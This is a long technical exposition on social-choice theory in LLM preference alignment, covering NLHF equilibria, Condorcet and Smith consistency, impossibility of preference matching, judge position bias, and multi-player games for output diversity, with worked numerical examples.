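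A mixed equilibrium requires a cycle at the top of the preferences, with no single response that beats everything in it. A cycle lower down is not enough to keep the answers varied. In the paper's example with four responses, the first three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. The fourth is the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy gives it every time.

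Such an equilibrium always uses at least three responses. If it used only two, one of them would beat the other, and the policy would do better by dropping the loser. The paper also proves that the equilibrium uses only responses from the top group, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. It doesn't have to use every response in that group.

The theorem limits what NLHF can add when a reward model is adequate. If some reward ranks every pair of responses in the same order as the majority, the response with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner and the game collapses to it. The paper proves that RLHF without a penalty chooses the same response when the preferences also fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In this case, more accurate preference data would not make either method's answers more diverse.

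### How often is there no Condorcet winner?

The same paper estimates how often the game has a mixed equilibrium. People can rank three responses in six ways. When the shares of people holding each ranking were drawn at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Ignoring ties, the rest had a Condorcet winner.

The estimate changes greatly as the number of responses grows. For m labellers and n responses, the paper proves that the probability of a Condorcet winner falls in proportion to

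n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of labellers, rounded up. With three labellers, the probability falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. With five labellers it falls as n^(−2/3), and with any even number as 1/n. The paper concludes that NLHF is likely to produce diverse answers when there are many possible responses.

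This result assumes that every labeller has a strict ranking of all the responses and that labellers form their rankings independently. In the simplest version, known as impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. The paper also proves the result for the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to these weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds as the number of responses grows. The probability still goes to zero if a minority of the labellers have arbitrary rankings instead.

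The Luce assumption weakens the paper's conclusion. If two responses have weights λ and λ′, a labeller prefers the first with probability λ/(λ + λ′), which is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the reward. In the population as a whole, the response with the highest weight is therefore a Condorcet winner, and the paper's theorem implies that NLHF collapses to it. The cycles in the estimated preferences come from asking only a few people.

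Suppose one response has a weight of 2 and a thousand others have a weight of 1. Two thirds of the population prefer the first response to any given rival. If three people vote on each pair, the first response wins a given contest 74% of the time and almost never wins all thousand. With 1,001 voters, the chance that it loses even one contest is far below one in a billion. NLHF defines its payoff by what a randomly chosen person would prefer, so the larger vote better approximates the game it is meant to solve. A preference model trained on a few labels per pair might learn some of the accidental cycles, or avoid them by generalising across responses.

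Under impartial culture, recruiting more labellers does not remove the cycles, because the population is exactly tied on every pair. Real opinions are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) calls impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites research showing that it greatly underestimates how often Condorcet winners exist. The paper also cites a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread.

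Condorcet winners are also common in simulations with more plausible preferences. Brandl and colleagues describe one with 15 voters, whose preferences were based on a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with 50. Mixed equilibria also tend to include few alternatives. Across several models of voters, with up to 30 alternatives, fewer than four had positive probability in the equilibrium on average.

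*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* considers language-model training with few labellers and a practically unlimited number of responses, whereas elections usually have many voters and few candidates. But most of those responses are different wordings of a much smaller number of answers. If there is no Condorcet winner because of a cycle among paraphrases, the equilibrium mixes wordings and a user still gets the same answer each time. The theorem about mixed equilibria is sound, but the frequency estimate is weak evidence that NLHF preserves output diversity in practice.

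### Exact ties

If exactly half the population prefers A and half prefers B, every response has a 50% chance of winning. Always answering A is an equilibrium, and so is always answering B or any mixture of the two. A policy that gives both answers wins no more often than one that always gives the same answer, so which policy training reaches depends on the starting model, the algorithm and any KL penalty.

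When people are evenly split between two answers, a small error in the fitted reward can make reward maximisation always choose one of them, as Swamy and colleagues object. The two-player game has the same problem when its preference probabilities are estimated from data. If the preference model estimates that 50.1% of people prefer A, the only equilibrium of the estimated game is to always answer A. But when preferences form a cycle, an error of this size barely changes the equilibrium.

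Ties can also involve only some of the responses. If A and B tie with each other and both beat everything else, every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, and all other responses have zero probability.

### Maximal lotteries in voting theory

Germain Kreweras proposed the solution of this game as a voting rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. The rule chooses a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the candidates. For any two candidates y and y′, let

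M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y)

be the majority margin. A lottery p is maximal if a candidate drawn from p has an average margin of at least zero against a candidate drawn from any other lottery. When there are no indifferent voters, M equals 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, so this is the same as winning at least half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF's solution is a maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people count as half a vote for each side. Annotators who choose at random when they are indifferent produce this automatically. Halpern and colleagues state the conditions more exactly: the equivalence holds for a single prompt, a finite set of responses and no regularisation.

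Because of this connection, decades of results about voting also apply to NLHF. Brandl and colleagues prove that, among rules that satisfy a few basic conditions such as continuity, only maximal lotteries meet two consistency requirements. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each choose a particular lottery, their combined electorate must also choose it. Swamy and colleagues see this as useful for developers who want to reuse preference datasets. The second is that adding variants of a candidate, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, must not change the probability of any other candidate. The variants must also share their total probability as they would in a vote among themselves.

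The cycle illustrates the requirement for variants. The equilibrium gives A, B and C one third each. If a developer adds C′, an exact copy of C that ties with it, A and B keep one third each, and C and C′ can split the remaining third in any proportion. If instead two thirds of people prefer C to C′, but C′ does just as well as C against A and B, then C keeps the whole third and C′ gets nothing. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* uses an example with exactly this pattern of payoffs to show that an equilibrium can leave out a member of the top group.

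RLHF reacts to copies differently. With three responses in the cycle, the average win rates are equal. Adding an exact copy of C that ties with it lowers A's average against the other responses to 44% and raises B's to 56%, because A loses to both C and its copy, while B beats both. C's average stays at 50%. A reward-maximising policy would now always answer B, even though preferences among A, B and C haven't changed.

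### Near-copies

Language models rarely produce answers that differ only in wording. They usually produce near-copies, and some readers slightly prefer one to another. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change a maximal lottery, no matter how similar they are.

For example, suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so the equilibrium policy always answers A. Now add A′, a rewording of A, and suppose 50.1% prefer B to A′ and 50.1% prefer A′ to A. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, so the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. Adding A′ therefore raises B's probability from zero to one third. The result is the same if all three majorities are 50.001%.

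This problem mainly affects close contests. Brandl and colleagues define their voting rules so that small changes in preferences cannot make the lottery jump if the original lottery is unique. Together with the result for exact copies, this implies that adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer barely changes the probabilities of the other answers, as long as the original preferences have a unique equilibrium. How close the copy must be depends on the margins. Within a cluster of paraphrases, however, a tiny preference for one wording can still move all the cluster's probability to it, which changes the wording of the policy's answers but not their content.

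Research on other voting rules suggests that this gap between exact and approximate copies is common. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds that guarantees for exact copies generally fail for near-copies under instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs. In real datasets, though, near-copies often left the results of both rules unchanged, and this happened more often when the two candidates were more alike. The study found no exact copies in large political elections.

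*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a modified maximal lottery to compare AI models and proves a related guarantee: adding a weaker version of a model already in the comparison, such as an old checkpoint, does not change the result. A paraphrase like A′ above, which beats the original in some contests and loses to it in others, is not a weaker version in this sense.

### What happens to minorities?

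The two-player game avoids picking an arbitrary winner from a cycle, but it does not protect minorities. In the 60/40 example, 40% of people never receive the answer they prefer. A mixed equilibrium can also leave out a large minority's favourite. Suppose 40% of people like answer D best, and the other 60% consider it the worst of four. Within both groups, people are split equally among the three rankings of A, B and C that form the cycle. A, B and C are then the favourites of only 20% of people each. Yet D loses to each of them by 60 to 40, so the equilibrium gives A, B and C one third each and never gives D.

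Minorities aren't guaranteed a sizeable share within a cycle either. In the first section's cycle, three groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. If the first group grows to 49.8% and the others shrink to 25.1% each, the equilibrium gives A and C 49.8% each and B only 0.4%, although B and C are the favourites of equally large groups. If the first group grows to just over 50%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and its share jumps to 100%. The smooth behaviour that Munos and colleagues describe therefore holds only while there is a cycle.

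Random dictatorship, a simple rule from voting theory, does give minorities a share. It picks one voter at random and selects that voter's favourite, which gives A 60% and B 40% in the two-answer example. Brandl and colleagues note that adding variants of one candidate doesn't change the probabilities of the others under this rule, but the variants might not divide their probability as they would in a vote among themselves. The rule also requires more information than NLHF uses, because pairwise preference probabilities don't always determine how many people like each answer best.

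One argument for following the majority is that it can serve people well on average. Halpern and colleagues consider people who value each response between 0 and 1 and compare responses according to a Bradley-Terry model, where η measures how reliably they choose the response they value more. When η is large, the best possible average value is, in the worst case, about η/2 times the average under NLHF. No method that sees only one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For RLHF without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. Even with NLHF's better guarantee, a policy can ignore the same people every time.

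## Can the payoffs be redesigned so that answers appear in proportion to their support?

In the preference game, a player's payoff is the probability that its response wins. A developer could instead pay the square of that probability, or its logarithm, and the new equilibrium might give minority answers a share. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study all such games together. The trained policy solves

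max_π min_π′ E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))],

where y comes from π, y′ comes from π′, and Ψ is a function that turns a preference probability into a payoff. The second player tries to make the first player's payoff as small as possible. For many choices of Ψ the two players' positions are not alike, so only the first player's equilibrium policy counts as the trained model.

Setting Ψ(t) = t gives NLHF. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, setting Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), the log-odds of winning, gives RLHF without a penalty. The payoff is then r(y) − r(y′), and since the first player can't affect r(y′), it maximises its own reward, r(y).

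### Two answers

Shi and colleagues call a game Condorcet consistent if, whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the only equilibrium policy is to give it every time. They prove that this holds exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

In the 60/40 example, a policy that always answers A earns Ψ(0.5) against A and Ψ(0.6) against B, so it earns at least Ψ(0.5) against any opponent. A policy that sometimes answers B earns less than Ψ(0.5) against an opponent that always answers A, because each B answer earns only Ψ(0.4). Always answering A therefore has the highest guaranteed payoff.

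The table gives the first player's payoffs for four choices of Ψ. The last is a made-up illustration that breaks the condition.

| Ψ(t) | Same answer | A against B | B against A | A's share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% |
| log(t/(1 − t)) | 0 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 100% |
| log t | −0.69 | −0.51 | −0.92 | 100% |
| −25(1 − t)(2t − 1)² | 0 | −0.40 | −0.60 | 60% |

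In the last game, the first player loses whenever the two answers differ, so it tries to match its opponent, who tries to avoid a match. If the first player answers A with probability p, it loses 0.6(1 − p) on average against A and 0.4p against B. It minimizes its worst-case loss by making the two average losses equal, which happens at p = 0.6. So with two answers, a smooth payoff can reproduce the population's split exactly, provided it gives up Condorcet consistency.

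### Three answers and the Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, a natural requirement is that the policy use only the top group from the previous section, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. Voting theorists call this the Smith set, and a game whose equilibrium policies never leave it is Smith consistent. For any Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this requires losing to pay less than a tie, as before, and also

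Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

In other words, the gain from winning a contest must equal the loss from losing it.

The cycle of A, B and C with two-thirds majorities shows the effect of the second condition. Against an opponent who mixes the three evenly, each answer's payoff is the average of Ψ(1/2), Ψ(2/3) and Ψ(1/3), which equals Ψ(1/2) under the condition. If we add an answer D that loses to each of the others by 49% to 51%, its payoff against this opponent is Ψ(0.49). That is lower than Ψ(1/2), so D has zero probability in the equilibrium.

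The payoff log t breaks the condition because a loss lowers it more than a win raises it. Against the same opponent, A, B and C now average −0.732, while D earns −0.713. D earns at least that much against any opponent, so the equilibrium policy always answers D. The game is still Condorcet consistent, even though D loses to every alternative.

A payoff that rewards wins more than it punishes losses has a different fault, because the variety it adds can come from answers outside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues prove that a Condorcet-consistent game guarantees a mixed policy when there is no Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is never below 2Ψ(1/2). The payoff t² meets this weaker condition. But suppose there are two cycles of three answers, again with two-thirds majorities within each cycle, and every answer in the first beats every answer in the second with 51% of the vote.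 Under t², an equilibrium policy gives about 23% of its probability to the second cycle, which is outside the Smith set.

The log-odds payoff satisfies both conditions, so it extends RLHF to cyclic preferences, but it changes the shares very little. In the previous section's cycle, groups of 40%, 30% and 30% each have a firm opinion about only one pair and choose at random on the others. A beats B with 70% of the vote, while B beats C and C beats A with 65% each. NLHF gives A, B and C 30%, 30% and 40%, and the log-odds game gives them 29.7%, 29.7% and 40.6%. Even a payoff that records only which answer has the majority is Smith consistent, although it jumps at 1/2 and so falls outside the theorem. Shi and colleagues consider this insensitivity a strength because a preference model can get the probabilities somewhat wrong without losing the guarantee. It also leaves a developer who keeps the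 guarantee little room to help minorities.

### Majority rule against proportionality

In the 60/40 example, Condorcet consistency requires the model to answer A every time, while preference matching requires it to answer A 60% of the time. The same conflict arises in any Bradley-Terry population with a single highest-reward answer, because that answer is a Condorcet winner.

The conflict also arises outside games. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that no rule for turning people's rankings into a policy can be both Condorcet consistent and proportional, even in a weak sense. The weak version requires only that each answer's probability be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who like it best. A Condorcet-consistent rule gives B a probability of zero, which is less than any positive fraction of B's 40% share.

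### The impossibility theorem

Giving up Condorcet consistency was enough to match a 60/40 split between two answers, but the made-up payoff in the table fails once there is a third. Suppose A, B and C should appear 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and pairwise preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. At that game's equilibrium, the policy gives A 31% of the time and B 69% of the time, and it never gives C.

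Shi and colleagues prove that no other smooth Ψ solves the problem in general. They start from a target policy π* that gives every answer some probability, and allow any payoff with two properties:

- when both players give the same answer, the payoff is a constant C;
- when they give different answers i and j, the payoff is f(π*_i / π*_j) for some smooth function f.

Neither C nor f may depend on the target or on the number of answers, n. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability depends only on the ratio of the two answers' target probabilities, so every smooth Ψ fits this description. According to the theorem, no such payoff makes π* the only equilibrium policy for every possible target.

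The proof begins by showing that if π* is the only equilibrium policy, the opponent must do equally well with every answer. If the opponent strictly preferred to avoid some answer, the first player would have room to adjust its policy without lowering its guarantee, and there would be a second equilibrium. So the sum

Σ_i π*_i · (payoff of i against j)

has the same value for every opposing answer j.

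Now move a tiny amount of probability in the target from one answer to another. The sums for any two other opposing answers were equal before the move and must still be equal after it, so they must change by the same amount. Working this out for all targets gives

f(x) + x f′(x) = constant.

The left side is the derivative of x f(x), so f must have the form f(x) = a + b/x. Putting this back into the sum gives

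a + [C + (n − 1)b − a] · π*_j,

which is the same for every j only if a = C + (n − 1)b. Unless b is zero, the payoff therefore depends on n, which the assumptions forbid. If b is zero, every payoff is the same and every policy is an equilibrium.

The argument varies four answers separately and uses at least five in total, so it doesn't rule out a payoff designed for exactly two answers. This is why the 60/40 illustration can work.

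### Ways around the theorem

The most direct way out is to let the payoff depend on n. Shi and colleagues give a payoff of this kind that does produce preference matching. After subtracting a constant, the first player gets 0 if the answers are the same and

−[P(y′ ≻ y) / P(y ≻ y′) + n − 1]

if they differ. This is again a game of matching the opponent, with a larger penalty for being caught with an unpopular answer.

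Knowing n is not enough. Under this payoff, the first player loses n when the two answers are different but have equal support, and loses nothing when they are identical. Under fair tie-breaking, both cases count as ties. If a game keeps that convention, the formula for f requires b to be zero, and preference matching is still impossible for five or more answers.

Shi and colleagues consider this design impractical because the number of possible responses from a language model, n, is enormous and unknown. Using the wrong n changes the proportions in which answers appear. For example, if three answers should appear 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, using the payoff for two answers makes them appear about 56.8%, 28.6% and 14.5% of the time. The design might suit a question with a fixed list of options, or a system that first sorts responses into a known number of distinct answers, but both would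 still need accurate preference odds.

The proof also assumes that f is smooth, because it differentiates f. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could succeed.

The theorem also covers only games without a regulariser. With one, an exact solution is easy to find under the Bradley-Terry model. If the payoff is the log-odds and each player also receives the entropy of its own policy, the first player maximises its average reward plus entropy, which is the preference-matching objective from the section on RLHF. But the opponent no longer affects the first player's best policy, so the game adds nothing to that objective. Shi and colleagues list regularised games with general preferences as an open problem. This case matters in practice because deployed versions of NLHF include a KL penalty, as Halpern and colleagues note.

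Finally, the theorem covers only two-player games. Cai and Zheng use a game with more players, which allows minority answers in a different way, as the next section explains.

### What pairwise preferences can reveal

Shi and colleagues assume that the right proportions are known, though they note that nobody has settled how to define them outside the Bradley-Terry model. One candidate is the share of people who like each answer best, but pairwise preferences may not determine that share.

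Two populations can be tied on every pair of answers yet differ in how many people rank each answer first. In one, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so nobody ranks B first. In the other, all six rankings are equally common, so a third of people rank B first. A method that uses only pairwise probabilities must treat the two populations identically, whatever payoff it uses. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that, with M answers, no such method can always give every answer more than 2/M of its proportional share.

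They propose a rule that does not require solving a game. For each answer, the rule takes the lowest preference probability the answer gets against any rival. This is an upper limit on the share of people who like the answer best, since those people would choose it in every comparison. The rule then makes each answer's probability proportional to its limit. In the 60/40 example, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule matches the population exactly. In the previous section's example of an excluded minority, answer D is the favourite of 40% of people and the last choice of everyone else. D's limit is 0.4 and the limits of A, B and C are one third each, so D appears about 29% of the time, whereas under NLHF it never appears.

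Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability of being chosen by the share of people who ranked it first, then took the lowest of these ratios. The rule scored 0.49, while RLHF and NLHF both scored zero. But the rule's choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for NLHF.

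The results for a language model were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on artificial preferences among ten colours, and the rule scored only 0.09, against zero for DPO. On general prompts with simulated groups of users, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when the groups differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the responses in these tests, which adds noise. Kim and colleagues call the findings initial evidence.

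Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps disagreement in the model. Developers fit several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed pairwise preferences, train a policy for each, and sample answers from the mixture of policies. They therefore don't have to encode every group's preferences in a single payoff.

### When the order of the answers matters

Human preference probabilities are anti-symmetric, meaning that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair always add up to one. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A. A neural network that reads one response and then the other may not have this property. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one in the original NLHF paper, do not guarantee it. They base this on how the models are built and did not measure how large the violations are.

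To see the effect on the theory, we can treat the learned model as Ψ applied to the true preferences. Condorcet consistency still holds if the model scores identical responses at one half and puts every other pair on the correct side of one half, but Smith consistency can fail. In the cycle with the extra answer D, suppose the model gives 0.60 where the truth is two thirds and gets everything else right. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, each of those three now gets about 0.478, while D gets 0.49. The equilibrium policy therefore always answers D, even though the model identifies every majority correctly.

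Language models that act as judges can make much larger errors. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models pick the correct one of two formal proofs, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialised in proofs, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, so it was mostly choosing whichever proof came first. These tests concern correctness, so they don't show how reward or preference models behave on questions of taste.

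Such a bias could even make answers look diverse. Suppose a judge always reads the first player's response first and gives that player a 95% chance of winning if it answers A against B, and 90% if it answers B against A, while identical responses tie. The first player gains by differing from its opponent, and its equilibrium policy gives A 47% of the time and B 53%. This variety comes entirely from the judge's bias.

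A simple fix is to score each pair in both orders and average the results, as *SCOPE* (2026) does to estimate how uncertain a judge is. This requires running the judge twice, but the averaged probabilities are always anti-symmetric. Averaging can't add information that the judge's scores lack, however. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the mean accuracy across the two orders is about 52%, barely above chance.

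## How does a game with more players make room for minority answers?

In the games covered so far, each player gives one response. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a user is more likely to want A, so always answering A is hard to beat. Cai and Zheng study a game in which the model gives k responses and the user picks one. A second copy of A doesn't help the 40% who want B, so a policy that sometimes answers B can do better than one that never does.

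### Robust and universal alignment

In the contest from the first section, a model's k responses compete with a rival's single one. Cai and Zheng call a policy (k, f(k))-robustly aligned if, on every prompt, it wins with probability at least f(k) against every possible rival. The NLHF policy is (1, 1/2)-robustly aligned because a single response from it wins at least half the time.

A family of policies, one for each k, achieves asymptotic universal alignment if f(k) approaches 1 as k grows. With enough responses, almost every user finds one at least as good as the rival's.

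A useful policy has to make f(k) rise quickly towards this limit. A policy that chooses uniformly among all possible responses will eventually produce every one, but it needs about as many samples as there are responses. If there are 1,000 responses and everyone has the same favourite, ten uniform samples include it only about 1% of the time.

Extra samples from an NLHF policy may not help. Cai and Zheng prove this with an example of two answers, A and B, where a fraction 1/2 + ε of people prefer A. The NLHF policy always answers A, so k samples are k copies of A. Against a rival that always answers B, they win with probability 1/2 + ε however large k is, so with a 51/49 split, even a thousand samples win only 51% of the time.

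This is a worst case. In the first section's three-way cycle, NLHF gives each answer a third of the time. By symmetry, k samples from that mixture win at least k/(k+1) of the time against any rival, which is the best guarantee possible in general. Extra samples don't help when NLHF has collapsed to one answer.

### The (k+1)-player game

To find a policy that benefits from extra samples, Cai and Zheng define a multi-player alignment game with k + 1 identical players. Each player chooses a policy and draws one response from it. Its payoff is

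u_j = P(player j's response ≻ the best of the other k responses),

where the user decides which of the other responses is best. In other words, a player wins if the user likes its response most out of all k + 1.

In the 60/40 example, suppose two opponents both answer A. A player who also answers A wins a third of the time if ties are broken fairly. A player who answers B wins 40% of the time, because everyone who prefers B chooses that answer. It is therefore not an equilibrium of the three-player game for all three players to always answer A. In the two-player game, the same switch from A to B lowers the payoff from 0.5 to 0.4.

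Cai and Zheng prove that the game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy π*, and that k independent samples from π* win at least k/(k+1) of the time against any rival response. A standard theorem guarantees that the equilibrium exists, because the players are identical and each player's payoff is linear in its own policy.

If k + 1 players each draw a response from π*, they all have the same chance of producing the user's favourite, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k+1). Since π* is an equilibrium, a player who switched to any other policy would win no more often than that. A rival who faces k samples from π* is in this position, so it wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time and the samples win at least k/(k+1) of the time.

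Two samples therefore guarantee a win rate of 67%, nine guarantee 90%, and 99 guarantee 99%. The policy π* depends on k, so developers have to decide before training how many responses to train for. A later section covers how such a policy performs when the user sees fewer responses than that.

In *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same guarantee for elections. They define a stable k-lottery as a probability distribution over candidates from which k independent draws beat a draw from any other distribution at least k/(k+1) of the time. When k = 1, this is a maximal lottery. Their proof uses a two-player game in which one side draws k candidates and the other draws one. Under fair tie-breaking, stable k-lotteries are the symmetric equilibria of the multi-player game. A single draw from a stable k-lottery wins exactly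 1/(k+1) of the time against k other draws from the same lottery, and no other distribution does better against those k draws.

### Why no method does better in general

Cai and Zheng give two examples to show that k/(k+1) is the best possible general guarantee. One uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two responses. If every response has the same reward, a user who sees k responses from the model and one from the rival is equally likely to pick any of the k + 1. The model then wins exactly k/(k+1) of the time, whatever responses it gives.

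The other example has m responses, and every ranking of them is equally common. If a model gives only k responses, at least one of the m appears among them with probability at most k/m. When that response is missing, a rival who gives it beats all k with probability 1/(k+1). No policy can therefore guarantee more than k/(k+1) × (1 + 1/m). For two responses out of 100, the limit is 67.3%, compared with the guaranteed 66.7%.

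Both populations are extreme, and a model can often do better when people are less divided. If everyone agrees on the best answer, a model that always gives it never loses.

### Solving the 60/40 split

The 60/40 example shows how the equilibrium changes with k. The figures below are calculated from the definition of the game, not reported by Cai and Zheng. They assume fair tie-breaking and two groups with firm tastes.

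Let each opponent answer A with probability p and B with probability q = 1 − p. Consider a player who answers A. Among the 60% who prefer A, this player ties with every opponent who also answered A. If there are N of them, it wins with probability 1/(N + 1), and averaging over N gives (1 − q^(k+1)) / ((k+1)p). Among the 40% who prefer B, it has a chance only if all k opponents also answered A. This happens with probability p^k, and it then wins with probability 1/(k+1). The payoff for answering A is therefore

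U_A = [0.6(1 − q^(k+1))/p + 0.4p^k] / (k+1).

If the equilibrium is mixed, A and B must have the same payoff. When all players use the same policy, their average payoff is 1/(k+1), so each answer must earn exactly that:

0.6(1 − q^(k+1))/p + 0.4p^k = 1.

For k = 2, this simplifies to p² − 1.8p + 0.8 = 0, or (p − 1)(p − 0.8) = 0. The solution p = 1 is not an equilibrium, because a player could switch to B and raise its payoff from 1/3 to 0.4. The equilibrium is p = 0.8. For k = 3, removing the solution p = 1 leaves p² − 11p + 7 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.678.

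| Responses shown (k) | A's share at equilibrium | User sees both answers | User finds favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% | 72% |
| 3 | 68% | 65% | 86% |
| 5 | 62% | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% | 99.7% |

An NLHF policy would stay at 60% in the last column for every k. But at k = 2, the equilibrium policy still gives the same answer twice 68% of the time.

The smallest minority whose answer survives also depends on k. In a two-answer game where all k opponents answer A, a player earns 1/(k+1) by also answering A, or the share of people who prefer B by answering B. B therefore survives only if its share of supporters exceeds 1/(k+1), which is a third at k = 2 and a quarter at k = 3. An answer with 5% support first appears at k = 20.

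With longer lists of answers, any answer that more than 1/(k+1) of people like best must still appear. Otherwise a rival could always give that answer and win more often than the theorem allows. Less popular answers may also appear, but this isn't guaranteed.

### From majority rule to proportional shares

A's share falls towards 60% as k grows, and Charikar and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Suppose a fraction α of people prefer an answer y to every answer in a group J. A stable k-lottery then gives the answers in J a total probability of at most 1 − α, plus an error term that shrinks roughly as √(log k / k). If J contains every answer except y, then α is the share of people who like y best, and the probability of y is at least α minus the error term.

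These shares add up to one, so for a fixed list of answers, each answer's probability must approach its share as k grows. In this limit, the multi-player game becomes random dictatorship, the voting rule that picks a random person's favourite. The previous section's impossibility theorem does not rule this out because it covers only two-player games.

The multi-player game also helps the minority in the example from the section on NLHF, where 40% of people like D best but the policy gives only A, B and C. D's share follows the same equation as B's in the 60/40 example, because D's supporters prefer it to the other answers and almost nobody else does. The three-player game gives D 20% of the time and A, B and C about 27% each. D's share rises to 32% at k = 3 and approaches 40% as k grows.

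However, adding players can eliminate compromise answers. Suppose 45% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 45% rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 10% like B best and divide evenly over which answer comes second. B beats each of the others with 55% of the vote, so NLHF always answers B. In the three-player game, players answer A half the time and C half the time, and never B. If one player switches to B, it always gets the votes of the 10% who like B best. It gets the vote of anyone else only when both opponents give that person's least favorite answer, which happens a quarter of the time. Its payoff is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, just below the 1/3 it would get by mixing A and C like its opponents.

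In this example, two samples from the equilibrium policy are the same half the time. When that happens, half of all users see only their last choice, although nobody ranks B last. B does not reappear until k = 9. Rewarding each player for being the user's favourite makes room for minority answers, but it can remove an answer that nearly everyone would accept.

### How the tie rule changes the answer

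The game can have a very different equilibrium if it scores ties differently. As Cai and Zheng define it for people with fixed rankings, a player must strictly beat every other response, so a player whose response matches the best of the others loses. In the 60/40 example, answering A then wins only if the user prefers A and no opponent gave it, which has probability 0.6q^k. Answering B wins with probability 0.4p^k. Setting these equal gives

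p/q = 1.5^(1/k).

The table compares A's share at equilibrium under the two rules, for the 60/40 split and for a 95/5 split. These are also calculations.

| k | 60/40, fair ties | 60/40, ties lose | 95/5, fair ties | 95/5, ties lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 55% | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 68% | 53% | 100% | 73% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% | 100% | 57% |

When ties count as losses, players have a strong incentive to avoid duplicate answers. As k grows, the two answers approach equal shares, however unpopular one of them is. At k = 10, an answer that 5% of people prefer appears 43% of the time under this rule and never under fair tie-breaking.

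Neither rule is always better for users. With one response, the 60/40 mixture gives 52% of people their favourite, compared with 60% for always answering A. With two responses, the policy from the game where ties lose does better, 76% compared with 72%.

The theorems also use different conventions:

- For fixed rankings, Cai and Zheng's main theorem uses the game in which ties lose for each player. The guarantee then counts a tie as a win for the model with k responses.
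- The theorem on stable k-lotteries uses fair tie-breaking, so it gives the same k/(k+1) guarantee under a stricter way of scoring.
- The result about repeated samples from NLHF needs fair tie-breaking in the two-player game. Cai and Zheng's general formula for NLHF counts identical responses as a win for the first player. Under that rule, the 60/40 example has a mixed solution, with A 60% of the time, and the policy no longer collapses.
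- In the Plackett-Luce model, ties have zero probability, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

The tie rule also affects an example that Cai and Zheng use to show that a policy can meet the guarantee without being an equilibrium. If two thirds of people prefer A, always answering A wins at least 2/3 of the time at k = 2. When ties lose, the symmetric equilibrium gives A about 59% of the time, but under fair tie-breaking, always answering A is the equilibrium.

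Cai and Zheng point out that the game can also have asymmetric equilibria. If everyone prefers A and a tie counts as a loss, two players can answer A while a third answers B. The third player earns nothing, but switching to A would only produce a tie, which also earns nothing. If ties were broken fairly, the third player would switch to A and earn 1/3. The k/(k+1) guarantee applies only to equilibria in which every player uses the same policy.

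### Firm disagreement or random choice?

The 60/40 calculations assume that people have firm preferences. As the first section explained, a 60% preference probability can also come from people who are nearly indifferent. The multi-player theorem covers both cases, but only firm disagreement gives a mixed equilibrium.

Suppose every user follows the same Plackett-Luce model, with exp(r) equal to 1.5 for A and 1 for B. The chance that a user picks from a set of responses is the set's total divided by the total for all the responses on offer. Two copies of A therefore beat one B with probability 3/4 and beat another A with probability 2/3. A policy that always answers A meets the k/(k+1) guarantee with no output diversity. A also scores higher than B against any set of opposing responses, so always answering A is the equilibrium for every k.

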